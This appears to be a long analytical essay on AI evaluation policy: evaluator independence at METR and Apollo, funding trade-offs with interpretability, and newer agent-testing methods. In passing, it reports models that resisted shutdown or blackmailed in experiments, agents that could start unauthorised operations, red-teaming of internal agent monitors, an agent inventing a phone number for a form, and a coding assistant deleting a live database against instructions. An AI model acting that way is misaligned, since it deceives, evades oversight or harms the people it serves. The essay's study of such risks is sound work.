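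Other evaluators have weaker terms. OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Apollo stops Apollo from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected to such ties in an open letter, Tom's Guide reports. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses significant free access to their models.

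The adviser also objects that evaluators hire from AI companies. METR's chief executive used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and several leaders of the UK institute came from the same two companies. Defenders answer that few people elsewhere understand these systems, and that financial regulators hire from banks for the same reason. The overlap is a weakness because former colleagues may share blind spots, but relying on companies for access is worse. A former OpenAI researcher with a legal right to inspect the company and publish the findings could be a much tougher auditor than a professor who needs the company's permission.

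### METR inside Anthropic

The best test of these arguments so far is METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Zvi quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, data on computing power, internal surveys, and the amount Anthropic spent on running agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to share information because it was too sensitive.

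METR found that the models' scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

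METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If that means 80% of the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before (1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18).

The doubling may be an overestimate, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff gave a far larger figure in informal polls, estimating that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

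METR could not have done this study from outside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's last public estimate of the acceleration, which excluded the newest of these models, was about 1.7. METR also reviewed public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

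Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow progress down. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

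The second reason is a good one, because a safety report that helped everyone speed up would defeat its own purpose. It justifies hiding the evidence from rivals, but not from a government body that could keep it secret. METR says the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. Zvi endorses a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should see the full report.

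The study may have been good publicity. METR published it on November 5, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and some investors must have liked the news that the company's research had doubled in speed. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* had warned, around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, that evaluators and companies both have a reason to promote alarming findings about what a model can do, because such findings attract attention and make the developer look impressive. But METR also told investors that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration, which a company would not want publicized.

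### Did anyone slow down?

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days after METR's report. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that in a share filing on October 26, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so METR's published report can't have caused the delay.

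METR's work may still have had some influence in private. Amodei first called for a slowdown on September 12, a month into the study. One of his reasons was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and METR was measuring this. But Amodei could see the same data without METR, and the reasons Anthropic gave for the delay were security and alignment. Outsiders also can't check how long the delay was, since nobody outside the company saw the original schedule.

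The ControlAI adviser knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked, postponed or constrained. Anthropic's delay doesn't provide a clear counterexample.

METR's original plan faced a more direct test over Anthropic's safety policy, which includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for agent benchmarks and now works at METR, said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed that threshold already. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood. Cotra can say publicly that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but the company set it and decides whether it has been crossed.

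Leicht fears that people will get used to alarming results that change nothing. In Leicht's view, if an evaluation shows that a model is dangerous now, evaluators should demand that the company stop. If it shows only a worrying trend, dramatic headlines will make later warnings easier to dismiss. Leicht thought the results at the time showed only a trend, and recommended that each evaluation end with a clear verdict, from "don't release this at all" to approval for release without limits.

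METR now does part of this by separating the present danger from the trend, as Leicht wanted. In its four-company pilot, METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected the danger to grow substantially within months. However, it did not tell any company to hold back a model.

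Some of METR's work helps both the companies and the public. METR's *Updates* page lists two exercises in which its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Both times they found new weaknesses, which the companies could then fix. Such work is useful even if it never delays a release. But the companies have every reason to welcome it, so it provides little evidence of how they would treat a finding that cost them money.

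### What would compulsory access change?

The strongest parts of the adviser's case are objections to voluntary access, and a law could address them. It could end silent withdrawals, let a regulator read redacted evidence, and decide in advance who acts on a bad result. These objections give evaluators a reason to press for legal powers, which METR's plan always required, rather than to stop testing.

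ControlAI's own campaigning also depends on tests. The adviser says the group now cites experiments in which models resisted shutdown or resorted to blackmail. This shows that test results can help the case for strict laws, but it doesn't vindicate METR or Apollo, because the experiments came from Anthropic and the research group Palisade.

Other problems would remain even if the law gave evaluators everything they wanted. Leicht observes that people interpret the same result in opposite ways. When a model schemes after a prompt encourages it to, worried readers see a dangerous ability, while sceptics see a model following instructions. A regulator who tried to write a legal limit on scheming would have the same argument with a company's lawyers.

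Evaluations can also make people complacent. Even a true statement that today's model can't cause a catastrophe may lead a politician to put off acting until it is too late. It would still be a mistake for evaluators to choose what they share so as to alarm people, as some who worry about AI think they should. If evaluators hid reassuring results, people would soon stop believing the alarming ones.

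## Did money for agent benchmarks crowd out interpretability and work on present harms?

Evaluations take money and skilled people's time. Some alignment researchers would rather see both go to interpretability, and AI ethics researchers to work on present harms. Both groups complain of crowding out, in which one kind of work gets less money, staff or attention than it would have if another had not grown.

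A fall in interpretability's share of the budget doesn't prove that evaluations crowded it out. Suppose a field's total budget grows from $100 million to $200 million, while its spending on interpretability grows from $30 million to $45 million. Interpretability's share falls from 30% to 22.5%, but its budget rises by half. Whether evaluations crowded it out depends on what it would have received without them, which the published accounts don't show. If it would have received $60 million, evaluations cost it $15 million. If evaluations attracted new donors to the whole field, and interpretability would otherwise have received only $39 million, it gained $6 million.

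Nobody can observe what would have happened without the money for agent benchmarks, but some evidence can help answer the question. Crowding out is more likely if agent benchmarks depend on the same donors or people as interpretability and work on present harms, if those resources can't grow quickly, and if the other work shrinks soon after benchmark work grows. Money, staff and attention should be considered separately, because a rich donor can double a budget in a year but can't double the number of experienced researchers in that time.

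### The $25 million call

Cotra announced Open Philanthropy's call for agent benchmarks on November 10, 2023. The call offered grants of $0.3 million to $3 million, and Open Philanthropy closed it in July 2024 after giving out $25 million. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

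The eight awards in the table add up to $10.6 million, about 42% of the total. Some of the records come from Longterm Wiki, a website that copies the funder's grants database.

| Recipient | What the benchmark tests | Grant | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University (Percy Liang) | Hacking | $2,937,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| New York University | Hacking | $2,077,350 | Open Philanthropy |
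| Center for Open Science | Evaluating, replicating and conducting research | $1,700,000 | Good Ventures |
| Princeton University (Karthik Narasimhan) | Software engineering | $1,045,620 | Good Ventures |
| Stanford University (Tatsunori Hashimoto) | Ideas for machine-learning research | $880,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| Princeton University (Arvind Narayanan) | AI research and development | $863,143 | Open Philanthropy |
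| Carnegie Mellon University (Graham Neubig) | Office and software work on the web | $547,452 | Longterm Wiki |
| Cambridge in America | Data science | $517,693 | Open Philanthropy |

Narayanan is one of the best-known critics of agent benchmarks, so at least one grant went to someone with a strong interest in building a better one. A critic of existing benchmarks can still want funders to spend more on benchmarks.

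The call ruled out several kinds of project that its critics would have preferred. Open Philanthropy clarified in April 2024 that it would not consider tests of agents' alignment, ethics or fairness, or of whether they refuse harmful requests. It also excluded broader studies of how language models affect the world, such as randomised trials with workers. Those studies belonged to a companion call, which Coefficient Giving closed after spending $2 million. The funder therefore spent about 12 times as much on testing what agents could do as on studying or forecasting their effects in the world.

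These rules show what the funder cared about, but they are not evidence of crowding out, because the funder might not have paid for fairness research under any call for proposals.

### The year other technical grants fell

The best evidence for crowding out is *Brief analysis of OP technical AI safety funding*, a LessWrong post based on a few hours of sorting Open Philanthropy's published grants by subject. By the time it was written, evaluations and benchmarks had received 68% of the $28 million in technical safety grants made in 2024, mostly through the benchmark call. Grants for all other technical work, including interpretability, had fallen sharply.

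| Year | Technical safety grants, excluding evaluations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8 million |

This is a fall of 83% in two years, and the benchmark call can account for at most about half of it. Spending dropped by $18.7 million in 2023, and the call opened only seven weeks before the end of that year. Even if the whole $25 million had gone to other technical research instead, spending in 2024 would have been about $36 million, still far below the 2022 figure.

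The post probably overstates the fall as well. Its author classified most grants by name alone and counted only those listed under risks from advanced AI. This count leaves out projects such as MATS, which trains researchers in alignment, interpretability and governance. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* lists two grants to MATS, worth $2.4 million, under a different heading. The database also omits most of the money that Open Philanthropy directs for other donors.

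According to the funder's annual review, *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, it committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024 and spent roughly $25 million on agent benchmarks. If the $50 million includes the benchmark spending, other technical research received about $25 million. That is more than twice the post's projection but still less than in 2022, although the two sources may define technical research differently.

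The review admits that the funder spent too slowly, mainly because it had trouble hiring senior staff and because the returns on its earlier technical grants had been disappointing. The second reason has nothing to do with benchmarks. A funder disappointed with alignment research may fund less of it whether or not something else looks attractive. Some interpretability researchers have also lost enthusiasm for their field's most ambitious goals.

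The staffing problem is connected to benchmarks because Cotra managed the technical safety grants and also led the benchmark call. In 2024 Cotra decided to focus on tracking AI capabilities and planning for the possible arrival of transformative AI within a few years. The search for a senior outside replacement failed, and a colleague, Peter Favaloro, took over the technical grants late that year. Interest in measuring agents may therefore have drawn Cotra's attention away from grants for other research. This seems a more likely way for benchmarks to have displaced interpretability than a shortage of money, since the funder says it should have been spending more.

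### Why the squeeze did not last

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had two calls for proposals open at once. It planned to spend about $40 million over five months through one of them, a *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research. The request listed 21 research areas, seven of which concerned making models more transparent, from monitoring their internal activity to building benchmarks for interpretability methods. Open Philanthropy also noted that interpretability had rarely outperformed methods that ignore a model's internals, and asked for alternatives to sparse autoencoders.

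The other call, for capability evaluations, offered grants of $0.2 million to $5 million but gave no total budget. Open Philanthropy wanted harder tests of dangerous abilities, better access for outside evaluators, and research on how to interpret results. It acknowledged that models had already mastered, or nearly mastered, some existing tests. A benchmark is therefore rarely a one-time expense, and evaluations could keep competing with other research for funding as long as models improve.

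The total has grown since then. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for technical safety, security and training in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and an expected total of over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, the funder committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The entire benchmark call equaled about 15% of the 2024 total and less than 2.5% of the total expected for 2026.

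Some single grants for other research are now larger than the whole call. In September 2025, FAR.AI, a technical safety research nonprofit, received $28.7 million over three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Its staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. The largest recent grant for measurement that Coefficient Giving mentions is $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

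None of these organisations works mainly on interpretability. Someone who wanted the money to go to interpretability could still object, but it would now be competing mainly with other alignment research. Coefficient Giving picked these grants as examples and doesn't break down its totals by subject, so its figures can't show whether interpretability's share has risen or fallen since 2024.

Later growth in funding also doesn't fully make up for a year with little of it. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more than money in two years. By that reasoning, a laboratory that missed a grant in 2024 may have lost time to hire and plan that a grant in 2026 can't restore.

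Interpretability has the advantage of other sources of money. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own interpretability teams, though they don't publish what those teams cost. Investors fund it too. Goodfire, a startup that builds interpretability tools, announced in April 2025 that it had raised $50 million, twice the size of the benchmark call. Companies and investors tend to fund methods that a company can use or sell, so their money is an imperfect substitute for grants to academics.

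Outside the companies, the field has depended heavily on one funder's judgment. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million for AI safety in 2025, while the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, gave $60 million. If Coefficient Giving had lost interest in a subject, other donors could not easily have replaced its grants. This is changing, and the digest expects Longview to direct about $350 million in 2026. In October, Olson (2026) also expected the stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic to create the world's largest charitable organisations (*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). Anthropic has since gone public.

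This growth could reverse. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor, have much of their wealth invested in AI. Chen asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and one person who commented on the draft leaned towards a probability above 10%. If that happened, funders would have to choose between benchmarks and interpretability in a way they don't now.

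### Would the money have gone to present harms?

The ethics researchers' complaint is harder to support. If Open Philanthropy had not funded benchmarks, the $25 million would probably not have gone to studies of discrimination or workplace surveillance. Its other large programmes in 2024 included malaria, clean water, farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness, so the money would most likely have gone to one of these causes or to other work on catastrophic risks.

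Research and advocacy on present harms have mostly relied on other donors. In October 2025, ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a coalition that plans to spend $500 million over five years on AI's effects on areas such as democracy, education and work. Its average of $100 million a year is less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. A Good Ventures grant to a benchmark does not reduce the coalition's budget, though ethics researchers can reasonably object to the imbalance in funding.

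The two groups of donors overlap a little. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI and has also supported the AI Safety Fund, which pays for safety research and independent evaluations. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the fund's other backers as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences, Tallinn and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Packard could have spent its contribution on present harms, so crowding out is possible here.

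Crowding out is more likely in future at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the foundation promised in March to give $1 billion within a year, for health research and for reducing AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health, especially children's. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), a single programme covers the safety of AI models, the protection of young users and preparation for biological threats. Any money this programme spends on testing agents can't go towards protecting children from chatbots.

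The foundation already gives away a good deal outside AI safety. In 2025 it gave $40.5 million to 208 community nonprofits, more than the total for the benchmark call, though not all of these groups work on harms from AI. It is also an awkward funder for research that blames AI companies, because most of its wealth is a stake in OpenAI. Ethics researchers who want to investigate OpenAI would still need independent funding, however much the foundation gives.

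### When governments changed the subject

The clearest loss for work on present harms came in February 2025, when the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This case fits the complaint better than the charities do, because a single institution with a single budget explicitly gave up a subject that ethics researchers care about. That budget, now £66 million a year, is more than three times that of the whole benchmark call.

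Agent benchmarks were probably not the reason. The government said it wanted the institute to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, crime, and chemical and biological weapons, and it presented the change as part of its plan for economic growth. Politicians elsewhere were also losing interest in the language of safety. Open Philanthropy complained that France had turned the next international AI Safety Summit into an "AI Action Summit" and sidelined safety. In June 2025, the US government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a similar emphasis on national security.

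The British institute still studies some present harms, such as political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots. It is unclear how much research on bias the change prevented, because the institute's remit doesn't show how much it had been spending on bias. If it had been spending very little, the announcement mattered mostly as a signal to other researchers and civil servants about what the government valued.

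### Too few people to spend it

AI safety now seems to be shorter of people than of money. Coefficient Giving says that its impact is limited mainly by staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. According to the funder digest, Coefficient Giving has 70 AI safety staff, which would mean about $14 million in grants per person in 2026. One of them writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient Giving had to close a call for proposals because searching for founders of new projects took so much time.

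The staff shortage also affects organisations that pass on grants from other funders. *Grantmaking*, a page on FAR.AI's website, describes a $12 million programme, funded by Open Philanthropy, for academics and independent researchers. One of its grants supports research into explaining the decisions of superhuman AI systems. At the time, FAR.AI could consider only researchers nominated by experts, because it lacked the staff to assess more proposals.

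When grantmakers are short of time, they may favour projects that are easy to judge. A benchmark grant usually produces something the funder can inspect and others can use, while a grant for theoretical alignment research may produce nothing. Companies also welcome benchmarks for testing and advertising their models. In its review for 2024, Open Philanthropy pointed out that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the benchmarks it had paid for. Nobody has shown that such considerations changed its decisions, and its largest AI safety grant has since gone to alignment research, where success is hard to measure. But it had no permanent head of technical grants for part of 2024, so being easy to judge may well have helped benchmarks that year.

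Researchers' time is limited too. People who can build a good test of an agent can often do other safety research, so the two fields recruit from the same small group. Jake Mendel, for example, used to be a research scientist at the evaluator Apollo Research. He now makes technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving and advises trainees on interpretability, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and could not spend those hours on Redwood's own research.

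These examples show that the two kinds of work compete for people, but also that people can move between them. A researcher who trains at an evaluator and later moves to interpretability is not a loss to the field. To find out which effect is larger, someone would need to follow a few hundred researchers over several years and record where they started, where they moved and which job offers they turned down.

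Attention is even harder to measure. The experiments that found no distraction effect from news headlines tested readers, not editors or officials. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reports that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is now funding newsroom coverage of AI. If the money pays for additional reporters, they could cover present harms as well as future ones. If it mainly influences what existing reporters write about, that would support the ethics researchers' concern about distraction.

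### Did the grants speed up AI?

Some people who worry about catastrophe object to paying for benchmarks for a different reason. They think benchmarks help companies build more capable agents. A hard public test gives developers a target and lets them check quickly whether a change has improved an agent. A rising score can also persuade investors that a product will soon work.

Cotra expected the call for benchmark proposals to have some effect of this kind, and asked others about it before going ahead. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities* (Cotra 2023) describes a letter to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full time for years on reducing existential risk from AI. Cotra wrote that better measurements would probably bring superhuman AI sooner, but that the benefits outweighed this harm. The main benefits would be convincing people that such AI was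 close, if it was, and making it possible to require precautions once models reached certain abilities.

Of the 30 people who replied, 11 were positive about the plan, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. Even if all 17 who did not reply had opposed it, 25 of the 47 people asked would still have been in favour. A more serious weakness than the missing replies is that Cotra chose whom to ask, stated a view in the invitation, and had influence over grants that many people in this small field depend on.

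Respondents to the survey were also told to ignore opportunity cost, so their answers cannot show whether the money should have gone to interpretability instead. Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author of AI 2027, raised opportunity cost anyway in his response. He was as confident as he ever gets on such questions that the plan would do more good than harm, but he thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do.

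Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superhuman AI, had no idea whether the plan was good. He feared that evaluations would give people a false sense of security, and he saw no workable way to respond when one revealed a dangerous ability. He wanted the effort to go into hard limits on AI's capabilities. His worry about the response has held up well, since no one was obliged to act when METR found that Anthropic's research had roughly doubled in speed.

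A commenter made a similar objection when Open Philanthropy announced its 2025 call in *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, arguing that no decision could be based on tests such as Cybench. The announcement's author replied that these tests were imperfect but already informed companies' safety policies and proposals for regulation, and that they would have to become harder and more robust before anyone could rely on them. The author added that AI companies were not the main audience for the results. That answer is reasonable if governments use the results, which the European Union has now given itself the power to do.

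Whether the grants sped anything up depends partly on how recipients used them. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, leaned in favour in Cotra's survey but said he would object if the money paid for something like a $5 million training run for agents. The call excluded projects whose main aim was to design better agents, though it accepted that some grantees would improve them along the way. In practice the two were hard to separate, because some recipients also build agents. Narasimhan coauthored SWE-agent, and Neubig co-founded All Hands AI, which develops an open-source coding agent.

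The effect was probably small, because SWE-bench came out before the call opened and companies that sell coding agents have strong reasons to write or buy their own tests. But if companies would have produced equivalent tests anyway, a charity had little reason to pay for them.

The grants are therefore easiest to justify where companies have little commercial reason to publish a good test. Hacking is the best example, and the two largest of the eight grants in the table paid for tests of it. According to Open Philanthropy, the British and American government institutes had used several benchmarks from the call to test leading models before release by early 2025. The grants for software engineering and office work are harder to justify, because companies are trying to sell agents that do such work.

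## What would a better test of agents look like?

Several critics of agent benchmarks, including the Princeton group behind *AI Agents That Matter*, have built alternatives. None of these methods replaces benchmarks, and each has faults that ordinary benchmarks don't have.

### Does the agent work every time?

An agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs of a task has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). A shop that lets such an agent issue refunds without supervision will lose money on some of them.

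An agent can average 90% on a benchmark by having a 90% chance of success on every task, or by always solving nine tasks in ten and never solving the tenth. Users of the second agent can learn which tasks to do themselves. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish the two with a measure of consistency. They run each task several times, calculate (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and average the result over all tasks. A task counts as 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and as 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 90% chance on every task therefore scores 0.64, while one that always fails the same tenth of the tasks scores 1.

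Consistency is one of four dimensions they borrow from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and on 26 of TAU-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out the 24 with known errors.

| Dimension | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Low for all models; small models were often as consistent as large ones |
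| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed data formats | Most models coped with broken tools and new formats, but many did worse after a rewording |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | Confidence now matches average success better, but on GAIA agents got no better at telling their successes from their failures |
| Safety | Had a language model search transcripts for broken rules and rate the harm | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

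Accuracy rose quickly over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on TAU-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The overall reliability score leaves out safety, because an average would hide the rare failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and disastrously the other 1%. Companies have since replaced the newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but OpenAI's records of its own research tasks suggest a similar pattern up to October 2026.

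These measures are easy to misread in isolation. For example, an agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent. Five runs is also a very small sample. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0 for consistency, but over five runs it will average 0.2 because some sets of five will be lopsided by chance. Including the 24 faulty TAU-bench tasks also made agents look overconfident, because the grader had failed some correct work in which they had high confidence.

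Reliability also depends on the information and tools an agent is given, not only on its model. Wiedmann and colleagues found that the information an agent received about its task affected its results more than model size did. Telling the agent to verify its answer barely changed its behaviour, while giving it a dedicated verification tool changed it substantially. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold per benchmark, so their results might differ with another.

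### A few real tasks, studied closely

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving an agent a few long, messy tasks in real settings. People may step in when an irrelevant obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA, blocks the agent, and researchers study the transcript closely instead of reducing it to a score. In one such test, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop, where real customers talked it into giving away stock.

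In the team's first test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything within about 45 minutes, for $25. Apple approved the app, but the agent spent about $975 over ten days checking for the reply.

A pass-or-fail grader would have recorded a success and missed most of what the researchers learned. The agent made up a phone number to fill in Apple's form. The app has a sound switch that does nothing. Partway through the wait, the agent reorganised its work without being asked and cut its running costs from $35 an hour to $3.

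People had to intervene five times. Kapoor and colleagues count only one of these interventions against the agent, which had forgotten where to find its login details. Another was needed because the scaffold crashed. They class the crash as an infrastructure fault but admit this was a judgment call. If an agent consists of a model and its scaffold, the crash is arguably the agent's failure too.

One success is also weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed, since an agent with a 5% chance could have produced it. It is enough for an early warning, because a spammer can try again, and the team told Apple about its results four weeks before publishing them. But one success can't show which of two models is better. No one can repeat the test exactly, either, because Apple's reviewers and the web both change, and a later agent might find an account of the first attempt online.

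### Questions with unpublished answers

The group then applied the method to AI research. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found two teams that had written papers but not yet published them. They gave an agent each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 for model fees and access to graphics processors, and then had each team review the agent's paper as if for a leading conference. This test, which they call a shadow evaluation, avoids contamination because the answers are not online. It also uses graders who have spent months on the same question.

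The authors scored the agents' two papers at 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had handled all the engineering. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, answered criticism by adding caveats, and left more than half of their budget for model fees unspent.

Two failures alone are weak evidence, since an agent with a 78% chance of success would still fail twice in a row about one time in twenty. The result is more convincing because the marks were very low and because GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes in a further run using OpenAI's own scaffold. In METR's November tests, agents were also weak at work that needs judgment. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to keep repeating the exercise.

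The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The researchers also have a reputation to defend. They acknowledge in the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position on whether AI will soon improve itself explosively, and say they would like "adversarial collaborators" in future. They did ask 12 of their coauthors for predictions beforehand, and the median guess was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. Of the 11 who predicted how the engineering would go, nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

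Close study depends on reading transcripts. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for ordinary benchmarks too, partly because a good score can hide dangerous actions. The core team spent over a hundred hours on the transcripts from the two research projects. Few evaluators can do that for hundreds of tasks, so evaluators use language models to read the transcripts, and the models miss things. AI companies also now tend to release only summaries of a model's written reasoning, so outsiders have less to read.

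### What changes when a person uses the agent?

In October 2026 the Princeton group published *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation* with researchers from Stanford, Brookings and the UK AI Security Institute. Chen and colleagues want evaluators to ask both whether an agent can automate a task and whether it can help a person do it. They argue that tests of automation show which work agents could take over but not how people could work better with them.

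An agent that completes more tasks can save less time. Suppose each of ten tasks takes a person an hour. Agent A completes six and hands over the other four as if they were finished. The person spends half an hour finding the fault in each of those four and an hour redoing it, which takes six hours in total. Agent B completes five and reports that it can't do the rest, which take the person five hours. Agent A scores higher on a benchmark that counts completed tasks, but agent B saves the person an hour more.

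A randomised trial can measure this kind of help directly, but the problems METR ran into with software developers can hide a large benefit. Suppose a programmer's tasks are all of similar length, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if the programmer keeps the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial will show no saving. Running several agents at once can also distort the result. If a programmer who used to finish one task an hour now runs three agents at once, each taking two hours per task, they will look half as fast when measured by time per task, even though they finish 50% more tasks.

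METR has been exploring automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts as an alternative to studies that require people to work without AI. The analysis relies on an estimate of how long the work would have taken by hand instead of a real comparison.

Records of agents in everyday use can reveal failures too rare for tests to catch reliably. If an agent does something destructive once in 100,000 tasks, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of catching it, while a company whose customers use the agent a million times should see about ten cases. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. But such evidence arrives after the damage, and usually only the company has it. Chen and colleagues urge businesses that deploy agents to share more of what they see.

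### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator, like METR's staff at Anthropic, works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. The evaluator may be able to see whether the company acts on its own warnings, which no benchmark can show.

Anthropic and OpenAI committed to such arrangements in September 2026. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point to early disputes over what evaluators may publish, and to limits on their time and information that could weaken their findings. These weaknesses are real, although Kalkar and colleagues belong to evaluation organisations and could benefit from the rules they discuss.

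Kalkar and colleagues' more original complaint is that embedding evaluators inside a developer suits only one kind of evaluation. Embedded evaluators examine the developer and its model, but much of the risk depends on where people use the model. The same model may need an outside check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each verdict to a particular version in a particular use, and would keep checking after release. However, the employer who buys the screening tool rarely has the developer's information, and the embedded evaluator may have no contact with the employer.

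The first legal requirements also focus on developers. From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of how the largest developers assess catastrophic risks, but the audits won't cover an ordinary hiring tool.

### Who can afford to check?

Nearly all these methods cost more than a single pass through a benchmark. Chen and colleagues report that testing several of the agents on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, cost tens of thousands of dollars. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of desktop computer use, ran each model only once, as the original OSWorld did, where a run could cost thousands of dollars per model.

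Cheap tests can also produce misleading results. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models ten to a thousand times the usual number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they raised the limit from a typical 64,000 tokens to 5 million. Scores rose substantially on that exam and on tests of hacking, mathematics and command-line work, and newer models usually got further with the larger budgets. An evaluator who can't pay for that many tokens may therefore underestimate both the models and the pace of progress. Some of the gains came in runs where the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, which a real user often can't do.

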